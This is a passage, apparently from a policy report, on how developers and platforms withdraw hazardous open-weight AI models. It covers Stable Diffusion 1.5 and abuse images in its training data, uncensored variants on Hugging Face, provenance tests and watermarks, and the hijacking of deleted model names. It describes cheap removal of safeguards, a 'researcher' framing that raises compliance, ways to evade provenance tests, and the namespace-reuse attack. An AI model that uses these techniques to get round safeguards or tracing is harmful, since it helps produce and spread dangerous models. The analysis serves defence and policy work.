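Faster withdrawal did not reliably limit a model's spread. The Microsoft team acted by far the fastest, yet commercial hosts ended up selling access to WizardLM-2, while GPT-4chan, which stayed up for days, remained available mainly in archives and torrents. Even a withdrawal within hours is too late if the model has attracted attention, because someone will have saved a copy. After that, the spread depends on how many people want the model. WizardLM-2 was a strong general assistant that companies could make money by running, whereas few businesses would want to advertise GPT-4chan.

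Acting within hours still had some value, because people who arrived later had to find a re-upload and trust that it was genuine.

The developer, the host and the owner also had authority over different copies. The WizardLM-2 team could only take down what was on its own pages. Hugging Face could remove any copy of GPT-4chan from its site, and even forbid links to others, but it had no control over the Internet Archive. Meta could demand removal from any site subject to US copyright law, because it had never given the public permission to distribute LLaMA. Microsoft had given that permission for WizardLM-2 through the Apache licence, so a copyright notice against re-uploads would have had little basis. Hugging Face could still have removed the re-uploads under its own rules, as it had GPT-4chan, but Microsoft had published no result from its test, so there was no official finding of harm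 to act on.

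## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a model withdrawn after its successors had been offered

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that make pictures from written descriptions. Version 1.5 came out in October 2022. People used it for art and design, and some used it to make child sexual abuse material. Within seven weeks a different company had released two versions trained on more strictly filtered images, but 1.5 stayed on its official page until August 2024. The replacements came long before the withdrawal, whereas UK AISI assumes the opposite order.

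### Two companies and one model

Patrick Esser of the New York company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich developed Stable Diffusion, and the London start-up Stability AI paid for the computing. Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI promptly asked the platform to take the model down, calling the release a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property.

In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, staff member julien-c wrote that Hugging Face had flagged the page as disputed and invited both companies to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for the "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers soon withdrew the request. The request might have come too late anyway, because one commenter joked about copying the whole repository while the argument went on, and the licence let anyone redistribute the model.

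The dispute left Runway in control of the old model's page, so Stability AI, which had released the later versions, could not delete it.

Commenters in the thread suspected that Stability AI had been delaying 1.5 until it could make pornographic and other objectionable pictures harder to produce. One predicted that such restrictions "will only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade".

### The filter in version 2.0

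Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. Its text encoder turns the user's description into numbers that guide each step. The model was trained on captioned pictures listed in LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, compiled by the non-profit LAION. The index includes the captions but not the images themselves.

For version 2.0, released in late November 2022, Stability AI started from a subset of LAION-5B selected for visual appeal and removed adult content, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. It used LAION's classifier, which gives each image a score from 0 to 1, called p_unsafe, that roughly estimates the probability that the image is sexually explicit. The model card, which Microsoft Azure reproduces, gives the cut-off for 2.0 as 0.1, a level that excludes many images the classifier scores as probably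 harmless.

Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, defended the filter as child protection. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he said no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model that had learned from both explicit images and images of children. Such a model can combine the two. Stability AI removed most of the explicit images from the training data and kept the images of children.

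Many users were angry about Stable Diffusion 2. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) described complaints about censorship and the lost ability to imitate celebrities and particular artists. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community, objected that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* explained why people saw the new version as a step backwards, although it produced sharper pictures at higher resolution.

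The filter was partly to blame, but Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with a new one called OpenCLIP, and many familiar prompts stopped working. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, gave the example of adding the painter Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt, which had reliably produced good fantasy art. Users suspected that Stability AI had deleted artists from the training data, but The Decoder reported that it had not singled them out for removal.

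Stability AI combined a safety measure with an unrelated technical change in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Even users with no interest in explicit pictures had to relearn how to write prompts, so the complaints about 2.0 are poor evidence of how many people objected to the filter. A developer that wants users to leave a hazardous model would do better to change as little else as possible in the replacement.

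### What version 2.1 gave back

Stability AI released version 2.1 on December 7, about two weeks later. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate people. It had therefore trained 2.0 further with a looser filter, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 to discard only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly explicit. The company said that many old prompts worked again and that the model rendered human anatomy better.

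The effect on safety differs between known abuse images and adult material. When LAION (2024) later checked its index against lists of known abuse images, the great majority of matches had scores above 0.99, so even the looser filter would have excluded most of them. But it would have let through a great deal of adult material with scores between 0.1 and 0.98, which was the subject of Mostaque's argument about combining.

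Neither filter could stop a determined user. Mostaque pointed out to critics that they could fine-tune version 2.0 on explicit images. He meant this to reassure artists, but people making abuse material could fine-tune the model too.

### How many users moved

Interest in version 1.5 did not fade during 2023, as it should have if most people had switched to its successors. Hugging Face users can "like" a model, and version 1.5 had about 10,700 likes in May 2024, according to the header of elit333's *Delete v1-5-pruned.ckpt* (2023), a discussion on the model's page. Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page had 3,790 that July. Version 1.5 came out only seven weeks before version 2.1, which cannot explain much of the gap.

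Likes accumulate over time, so they are a poor measure of current use. Downloads are a better one. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports a finding by Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, that 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in one month in the summer of 2024. The article is by two AI safety experts who were campaigning for the model's removal. At the time, 1.5 was the most popular image generator on the platform, 21 months after the release of 2.0. Automatic repeat downloads inflate such counts, as they do for gpt-oss-120b, but they would have inflated rival models' counts too.

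Derivative models gave people another reason to stay with version 1.5. A user with a collection of adapters for it would have had to find or train new ones for 2.0 or 2.1. The article reports hundreds of models derived from 1.5 on one platform. Many other people never chose a version. Software makers had built the old model into their applications, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

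The successors found users, but nobody seems to have counted how many came from 1.5 and how many were new to Stable Diffusion. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 cannot have made people abandon 1.5 much faster, because 2.0 was worse than 1.5 at making pictures of people, one of the most popular uses.

### Abuse images in the training data

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on December 20, 2023, made the case for withdrawing 1.5 much stronger. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, had examined LAION-5B for links to images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

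Nobody could do this by looking through 5.8 billion pictures, and viewing abuse images is itself a serious legal and personal matter. Thiel's method, which 404 Media also described, avoided it:

1. Classifier scores narrowed the index to images that were likely to be explicit.
2. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computed a fingerprint of each image and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. These fingerprints stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file.
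3. Outside organisations checked the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.
4. A nearest-neighbour search looked for images that closely resembled the confirmed ones. This can turn up abuse images that are on nobody's list, which then also need checking.

The researchers did not view any abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the links to the Canadian centre and to its US counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

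O'Brien and Hadero reported more than 3,200 suspected images, while LAION prefers the figure of 1,008. Both figures come from the same study. They differ because outside organisations had validated only about a third of the suspected images, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'*.

Even the larger number is less than one in a million of the links in LAION-5B, so it is unclear how much these images contributed to the models' abilities. Researchers had previously assumed that image generators produced abuse material only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford group thought that direct exposure to abuse images probably also influenced the models, especially where the same victim appeared many times. Measuring that influence would require training a second model without the images and comparing the two.

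Campaigners writing in IEEE Spectrum argued that a developer should withdraw any model trained on abuse images because of how it was made. They consider that any use of such a model harms the children in those images again, even if the output is a landscape. They applied this argument to every model trained on LAION-5B, which is probably too broad, given what the filters for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 would have removed.

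### What a cleaned dataset repairs

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, a day before the report came out, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg and not from Stanford, which had known of them for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because with earlier notice LAION could have withdrawn the index quietly, before anyone had a reason to look for an old copy.

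LAION spent the next eight months on a replacement. Child-protection organisations gave LAION 16.2 million hashes, 14 million from the Canadian centre and the rest from the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down. Thiel supplied several thousand more. LAION had computed hashes for the images in its own index in early 2023, to stop anyone sabotaging the data by swapping in different pictures, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008.

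LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by the time of the Stanford study. That fairly describes the danger to somebody using the index in 2024. It is less reassuring about Stable Diffusion, because some of the dead links may have worked in 2022, when Stability AI and Runway were training their models. The limit also covers only images that the organisations already knew about.

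To allow for unknown images, LAION also removed entries from the new index that had both a p_unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text. The resulting version, Re-LAION-5B-research, leaves out about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 for every known match but only 1.1% of the original index. A stricter version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, leaves out 176 million entries, including most adult images. LAION published both on August 30, 2024, and asked users for their affiliation before granting access.

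People who held the old index could compare it with the new one and delete whatever was missing from the new one, without downloading the new one in full. The comparison does not reveal which few entries lead to abuse images, because the two lists differ by tens of millions of entries, most of them harmless. This is an unusually good design for a replacement, since people can use it to repair the copies they already hold, if they are willing to run the comparison.

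Websites could also disable part of the old index without the holders' help, because deleting an abuse image breaks the link to it in every copy of LAION-5B. But anyone who had already saved the images still had them. Thiel told 404 Media that whoever had downloaded the full dataset possessed abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

| Step | Dataset copies already held | Models trained later | Models already trained |
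|---|---|---|---|
| Websites delete the images | Links stop working, but saved images remain | Developers cannot fetch those images again | No change |
| LAION withdraws LAION-5B | No change | Developers need an existing copy or another dataset | No change |
| LAION issues Re-LAION-5B | Holders can remove the known links | Developers can avoid the known images | No change |

The last column is the same throughout because a model no longer uses its dataset once it is trained. Training on a picture slightly adjusts a very large number of weights, and other pictures adjust the same weights, so there is no separate record of the picture to delete afterwards. Version 1.5 worked exactly the same way on August 31, 2024 as it had two years earlier.

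A model trained on a cleaned dataset is not necessarily safe. If a model can produce abuse material by combining adult images with photographs of children, removing 2,236 links from the dataset leaves that ability largely intact. Thiel's report recommended against training the same model on both erotic images and material depicting children, according to Courthouse News. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B follows that advice more closely than the ordinary one.

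Google had faced a similar problem with Imagen, an image generator it had built partly on a LAION dataset but not yet released. In 2022 an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. Google decided not to make the model public, O'Brien and Hadero report, so it had no released copies to withdraw.

### Runway deletes its page

Thiel's report recommended that developers and platforms retire models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and stop distributing them "where feasible". Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero that it hosted only filtered versions and had not released 1.5. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told them of the model: "We can't take that back." Thiel hoped only that legitimate platforms would stop offering it, so that it would remain available only in the least reputable parts of the internet.

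The model remained available for another eight months. In August 2024 the campaigners asked Hugging Face why it was still hosting 1.5. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company did not tolerate abuse material and encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant designed to suppress inappropriate images. On August 29, the model disappeared from Hugging Face. The company said it had not removed the model and referred the campaigners to Runway, which did not reply to them.

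Runway told the press the next day that the removal was a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively ...", as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. The campaigners thought their questions had prompted the decision, and the timing supports this, since one of them had contacted Runway only days before. But Runway's stated reason may be true, and the company has not confirmed any other.

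Whatever the motive, the wording limited what the removal could achieve. A small company using 1.5 in a product would learn from the wording that the model was old, but not that researchers had found abuse images in the training data or that the company might want to stop using its copy. As with WizardLM-2, other hosts received no finding of harm to act on.

One of them had already declined to act. A second platform told the campaigners it did not know what data had gone into version 1.5 and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By then the Stanford findings had been public for eight months. The platform also hosted the hundreds of derivatives, which Runway could not have deleted.

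### Re-uploads and broken software

One re-upload of version 1.5 was online within about nine days of Runway deleting the official page. In November 2025 its public counter showed 2.36 million downloads in a month, a little over a third of what the official page had recorded before the deletion.

The whole drop cannot be credited to the withdrawal, because the two figures are fifteen months apart and newer image generators had appeared in the meantime. Some users had also moved to other copies, which this counter does not include. Still, over a year later, the model had more than 2 million downloads a month, even though its developer had abandoned it and its connection to child abuse was well publicised.

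Part of the explanation is that many programs contain the address of a page on a hosting platform instead of the model's weights. The first time someone runs such a program, it downloads the files from that page and saves them. When the model's developer deletes the page, installations that already have the files keep working, but new ones fail.

In mid-2025 the user aki0327 tried to download 1.5 for DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning an image model on a few photographs of one subject. The page returned a "not found" error. aki0327 assumed there was a problem with the licence agreement and asked Hugging Face to reset it. Another user explained that the developer had deleted the model and suggested an identical copy. On the page of an add-on that depends on 1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned that the original was gone and advised people to use another source.

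In both cases the simplest fix was to change an address, and the software then ran the same hazardous model. Switching to a successor would have taken more work, and the add-on would have been incompatible with it. The deletion mostly inconvenienced people who were setting up something new and did not yet know where else to find the model.

Runway could have used the failed downloads to reach people who were about to use version 1.5. A notice at the old address could have explained the problem with the training data and recommended a safer model. Instead, an unexplained error sent people to forums, where the usual advice was to use a copy.

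By mid-December 2025, Stability AI's pages for the successors, versions 2.0 and 2.1, had also disappeared from Hugging Face. The 2.1 page was still up on September 24, with 4,030 likes, only 240 more than 14 months earlier. In *Repository Not Found for url*, a thread on an online course's forum, a learner described an exercise meant to generate an image of a mango with a worm hole for a lesson on food inspection. The learner was told to use a saved copy of version 2.0 but could not find one, and the program failed when it tried to download the model from Stability AI's page instead.

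Anyone who had switched from 1.5 to the more carefully filtered 2.1 now had to switch again or find a re-upload of 2.1 as well. Stability AI had newer models to offer by then, but a successor that disappears after three years gives people little reason to give up an older model they can still get.

### Abuse before and after the withdrawal

People were making abuse images with open models on a large scale well before Runway acted. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal, according to IEEE Spectrum. Some offenders had fine-tuned models on real abuse images to depict particular victims.

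In March 2026, a year and a half after Runway's page disappeared, Casper and colleagues named altered image generators as the main tools for this abuse. Part of their evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's work in 2024, so that part reflects the period around the withdrawal more than its later effects. They also do not separate derivatives of version 1.5 from those of other models. The abuse clearly continued, but there may have been somewhat less of it than if the official page had stayed up.

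Any such reduction would have come mainly from new offenders. An offender who already had 1.5 and a set of fine-tuned variants lost nothing when Runway deleted its page. Someone starting in 2025 had to search a little longer, and could skip the original by downloading a derivative already adapted for explicit images.

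## Finding and removing altered copies on Hugging Face

Runway could delete its own page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not the derivatives other people had made. Hugging Face can delete anything on its site if it can find the right files. The platform held 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Uploaders choose the names, tags and descriptions of their repositories.

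### Five thousand models from Civitai

In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site blamed pressure from payment processors and new laws in the US and Europe. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and some users spent it organising an archive on Discord. They also shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

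Later that year, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, all of them previously on Civitai. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had counted at least 50,000 such models that Civitai deleted, so roughly one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face. Most depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had earlier shown that people used Civitai's models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent.

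The archivists gave their uploads names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face found nothing. People looked the models up on a separate website, which linked each deleted Civitai model to its new location on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment. Its content policy bans sexual content created without explicit consent, but did not explicitly ban models of real people. Banning them would be awkward because two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin and could be used for satire.

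Hugging Face has removed some material of this kind. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* followed up on users the publication had reported in an earlier investigation. Some or all of their uploads were gone, but most of the users still seemed to have accounts. The article also described new tools aimed at senior US politicians.

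Removing altered copies would solve only part of this problem, because some models comply with harmful requests without being altered. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested the top nine image-editing models on Hugging Face and found that seven readily complied with simple requests to undress women, according to The Verge's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children*.

### Models marketed for cyberattacks

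People who upload uncensored language models usually advertise them as such. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which all mean that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is about one in 500 of the platform's models. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out models that uploaders didn't tag.

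In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reported in November that the same uploader was still offering another GLM-5.3 variant without safeguards, which people could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader said this variant refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account offered a variant "built for offensive cybersecurity" that its makers said they had tested on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

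Hugging Face's policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Whether the first prohibition covers a model that answers everything depends largely on the word "designed", because the model will write malicious code on request but its maker may have designed it for something else. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more.

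If Hugging Face acts only on a model's stated purpose, an uploader can comply by deleting a few words from the description and leaving the weights unchanged. Deleting those words makes the model a little harder for would-be attackers to find. But uploaders would also learn to stop labelling their models, and Hugging Face would then need technical ways to find them.

Unskilled attackers may give up if ready-made altered copies are removed from Hugging Face, but removal doesn't stop people from making new ones. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 removing the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights, which cut its refusal rate to about 1%. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that distributing the results to everyone is a different matter.

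The underlying models are capable enough for altered copies to be a concern. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request.

Hugging Face's reporting procedure may worsen a newly discovered hazard. Anyone can report a repository from its page, but the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That discussion gives people a reason to save a copy before staff act, as the gradual restrictions on GPT-4chan did.

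### How much the safeguards were preventing

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists exploiting online services, compared uncensored variants with ordinary models in the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the 27 were uncensored variants that anyone could download from mainstream platforms.

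The testers had listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in the pilot. They wrote each request in three forms: one stating a harmful purpose, one giving no purpose and one claiming to come from a researcher. They sent each request as a single written message, with no follow-up. The graders recorded whether the model complied and whether its answer gave the user more than an ordinary web search would.

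The two uncensored variants complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% provided the content after warning about the danger. About a third of all answers gave help beyond what a search would return. Changing only the stated reason from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

Safeguards therefore prevented many dangerous answers, and taking uncensored variants off a platform removes the most reliable source of them. But a user who is willing to lie can get many of the same answers from an ordinary model. The two variants tested are too few to represent thousands. Compliance rates also don't measure whether the answers are accurate, and removing safeguards sometimes damages a model's other abilities. The single-question format probably makes the ordinary models look safer than they are, because real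 users rephrase and try again.

### Matching exact copies

The easiest way to find copies of a withdrawn model is to look for identical files. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 uses a file's contents to calculate a number called a hash, which is written as 64 characters. Identical files always have the same hash, and two different files have practically no chance of sharing one. A platform can store the hashes of everything it hosts and check a new upload's hash against those of banned files almost instantly.

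Renaming a file does not change its hash. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the SHA-256 hash of every model Civitai had deleted, and the archivists' website could be searched by hash. 404 Media used the list and the website to find the disguised copies. Hugging Face could have compared the listed hashes with those of its own files.

Matching files by hash fails if anything in the file changes. SHA-256 is designed so that altering a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of the hash, so the hashes of two nearly identical files look unrelated. Quantizing a model, training it further or merging it with another changes almost every weight, but even editing a line of descriptive text stored in the same file is enough to change the hash. PhotoDNA tolerates small changes but works only for pictures, so to recognise an altered model, a platform has to compare the models themselves.

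Anyone looking for altered copies cannot rely on uploaders to say where their models came from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face list the model they were derived from, and more than 60% have no documentation.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models were trained independently that needs only their weights. It relies on the order of the thousands of hidden units in each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. A fine-tuned model usually keeps the order of the model it came from, whereas two models trained from separate random starting points would have similar units in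 the same positions only by chance.

The test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairs are in the same order in both models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

   r = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *dᵢ* is how many places unit *i*'s partner is from position *i*.
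4. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well by chance, then combine the p-values from all layers.

In a layer with only five units, if each unit's best partner is in the same position in the other model, every *dᵢ* is 0 and *r* is 1. If the partners of units 1 to 5 are in positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and *r* is −0.3. A perfect match across five units would be weak evidence, since a random pairing produces one once in 120 times. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible.

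Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number used to train the original. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

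This version of the test fails if someone reorders the hidden units, which can be done without affecting the model's performance. It also requires both models to have the same architecture. A second version avoids both problems by pairing the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that someone would have to reorder together. If the models are related, the two pairings agree whatever the order. This version gave values close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers had replaced a whole layer and retrained it from scratch. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its values behaved like exact probabilities, although they are not.

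Neither version can detect a new model trained on a withdrawn model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent because it started from its own random weights, although it may have learned the same dangerous skill.

### Testing a model through its answers

A hosting company that sells access to a model may not let outsiders see the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) therefore describes a way to test whether one model derives from another using only their outputs. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect and the original and counts how often both produce the same next token. It repeats the comparison with unrelated "control" models, since any two competent models will agree fairly often.

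In a hypothetical example, a suspect model agrees with the original on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the test would classify the suspect as derived from the original. It would not do so if the suspect agreed with the original on only 460 prompts.

When run on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b. The experiments ran on one computer with four graphics processors. The test can err when two developers train separate models for the same narrow task, such as medical diagnosis, or when a derivative has changed so much that it keeps little of its parent's behaviour.

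The method suits an investigator with a few suspects better than a platform checking every model it hosts. Its standard setting allows up to a 5% risk of a false alarm for each suspect, which could mean more than 160,000 false alarms across 3.27 million unrelated models. A platform could require stronger evidence, but it would then need more prompts or miss more derivatives. With the weight-based test, a platform could require odds of a trillion to one against a false alarm and still catch all 69 related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' data.

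Nikolić and colleagues did not design their test to catch people who alter a model's answers to hide its origin. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent method of the same kind, also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests, but the tester needs the original model's training data, which developers may be reluctant to disclose because of copyright. The tester also has to either collect a great deal of output from the suspect model or retrain several models.

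### Rebuilding a family tree

A test for shared origin does not show which model came first. If someone fine-tunes Llama into a hazardous model, every other Llama derivative will match it, including a harmless one that gives advice on crops. To remove only the hazardous model's descendants, the platform has to know which model was derived from which.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstruct the family tree of a set of models from two patterns in their weights. First, the further apart two models are on the tree, the more their weights differ. Second, extreme weight values become more common during a model's original, general training and rarer during later specialised training, so the parent of a specialised model normally has more of them. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both patterns.

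The researchers tested the method on more than 500 models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves so that they knew the correct links. The method placed 94% of links correctly when all the models had undergone full fine-tuning, and between 96% and 100% when the researchers had used adapters instead. Accuracy fell to between 83% and 90% when a collection mixed the two, as real ones do. Quantizing half of the models changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

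It also made only one mistake on the five official versions of Stable Diffusion from 1.1 to 1.5, when it classified version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 although the two are siblings.

Each run took seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor. Mapping all of Hugging Face would be much harder, because 3.27 million models form more than 5 trillion pairs. But a platform looking for descendants of one withdrawn model needs at most 3.27 million comparisons to find the model's relatives, and far fewer if it first discards models with a different architecture. It then has to build a tree only for those relatives.

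Hugging Face can scan all its public model repositories despite the amount of data they hold, since an outsider has already done so. Faisal reports that the security researcher Root0ne recently scanned them for hidden malware, including 2.56 petabytes of weights in a format popular for home use. The scan found five malicious repositories, two of them offering "uncensored" models. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available from another host, Ollama.

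The family-tree method has gaps that matter for enforcement. It does not fully handle merged models, and it requires knowing whether a model's training was general or specialised. Reordering a model's hidden units should also disrupt the method, because it compares weights position by position.

### Watermarks

Before releasing a model, a developer can make it easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text that a detector can recognise. Closed models can add the watermark while generating text. *MarkTune* (2025) points out that users of an open model control the generating software and can turn this step off, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights. The model then produces watermarked text wherever it runs, which could help identify a withdrawn model that a company is using behind its website.

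Current watermarks survive compression much better than further training. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested the OpenStamp watermark on two models with about 7 billion weights each. After a model was quantized or lost 30% of its weights, the detector still recognised 85.6–94.8% of the marked text. After 500 steps of further training, it recognised 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other.

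Other schemes have the same weakness. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a detection rate of 70% after 300 steps of training and 37% after 1,500, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text. The best competing scheme reached 48% and 23%. Most of this loss can happen unintentionally, since people routinely fine-tune models for ordinary reasons.

An older type of watermark is a pattern in the weights that the owner can read without running the model. The first such scheme, from 2017, failed if someone overwrote the mark with a new one, according to *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), and later schemes failed against stronger attacks. A platform that can read a model's weights has less need for a watermark because it can compare them with the original weights.

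| Change to the copy | Does the file hash match? | Does comparing weights reveal the origin? | Does a watermark in the output survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantization | No | Usually | Usually |
| Further training | No | Yes, even after extensive training | Often not |
| Reordered hidden units | No | Only with Zhu and colleagues' second test | Yes, because the output is the same |

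### What a match justifies

A match proves where a model came from. Whether that is a reason to remove it depends on the hazard. If the developer withdrew the original because its training data contained abuse images, every descendant still derives from a model trained on them. If the original was too capable in a dangerous field, most descendants will have kept the ability, though someone may have trained one to be safer. If the only fault was weak safeguards, someone may have fixed them in a descendant.

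Automatically deleting every match would therefore remove many harmless models and work that people may not have saved elsewhere. Platforms could instead suspend downloads of close copies, send more distant relatives to a reviewer, and notify owners of the remaining matches of the hazard found in the model they built on. Notifying owners could do more good than deleting their models, since most presumably do not want a dangerous flaw in their product. Nikolić and colleagues suggest a similar use inside large companies, where an audit may find a problem in one model and nobody knows which teams have built on it.

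All of this applies only to files stored on Hugging Face. If the platform became good at finding altered copies, some uploaders would move to hosts that don't screen for them. The Civitai archivists have shown that a few hundred people can organise such a move quickly.

### When someone else takes a deleted name

Removing a model can create a new danger if the owner deletes the account that hosted it. Software usually requests a model from Hugging Face by account name and model name, and anyone can register the name of a deleted account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how an attacker can use this to deliver malicious files to software that still uses the old name.

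The attacker registers the abandoned account name, creates a model with the same name as before, and uploads files containing hidden code. Programs that had been failing since the deletion then download the attacker's version and begin working again. The attack is even harder to notice if the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and the programs never stop working. Once the attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same programs receive the malicious files.

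Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this works on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services listed models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the computing environments that ran them. On Google's service this environment was isolated and had limited reach, and the researchers removed their code afterwards.

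Google received a report of the problem in February 2025 and now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. Thousands of open-source projects also contain names that someone could take over, and no cloud company checks those names for them.

A developer that withdraws a hazardous model can prevent others from taking over its account name by deleting the weights but keeping the account. It can also leave a notice at the model's old address, which Runway did not do for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A platform that bans an uploader should likewise prevent anyone else from registering the name. Software makers can protect themselves by recording the hash of the file they expect and refusing to load anything else, because an attacker who takes over the name cannot produce a different file with the same hash.

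## Kimi K3: a hazard reported before the weights were published

Unlike in the cases described so far, the warning about Kimi K3 came before people could download the model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, sold access to K3 for eleven days in July 2026 before publishing its weights. Four days before publication, the British and US governments reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

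### Eleven days in July

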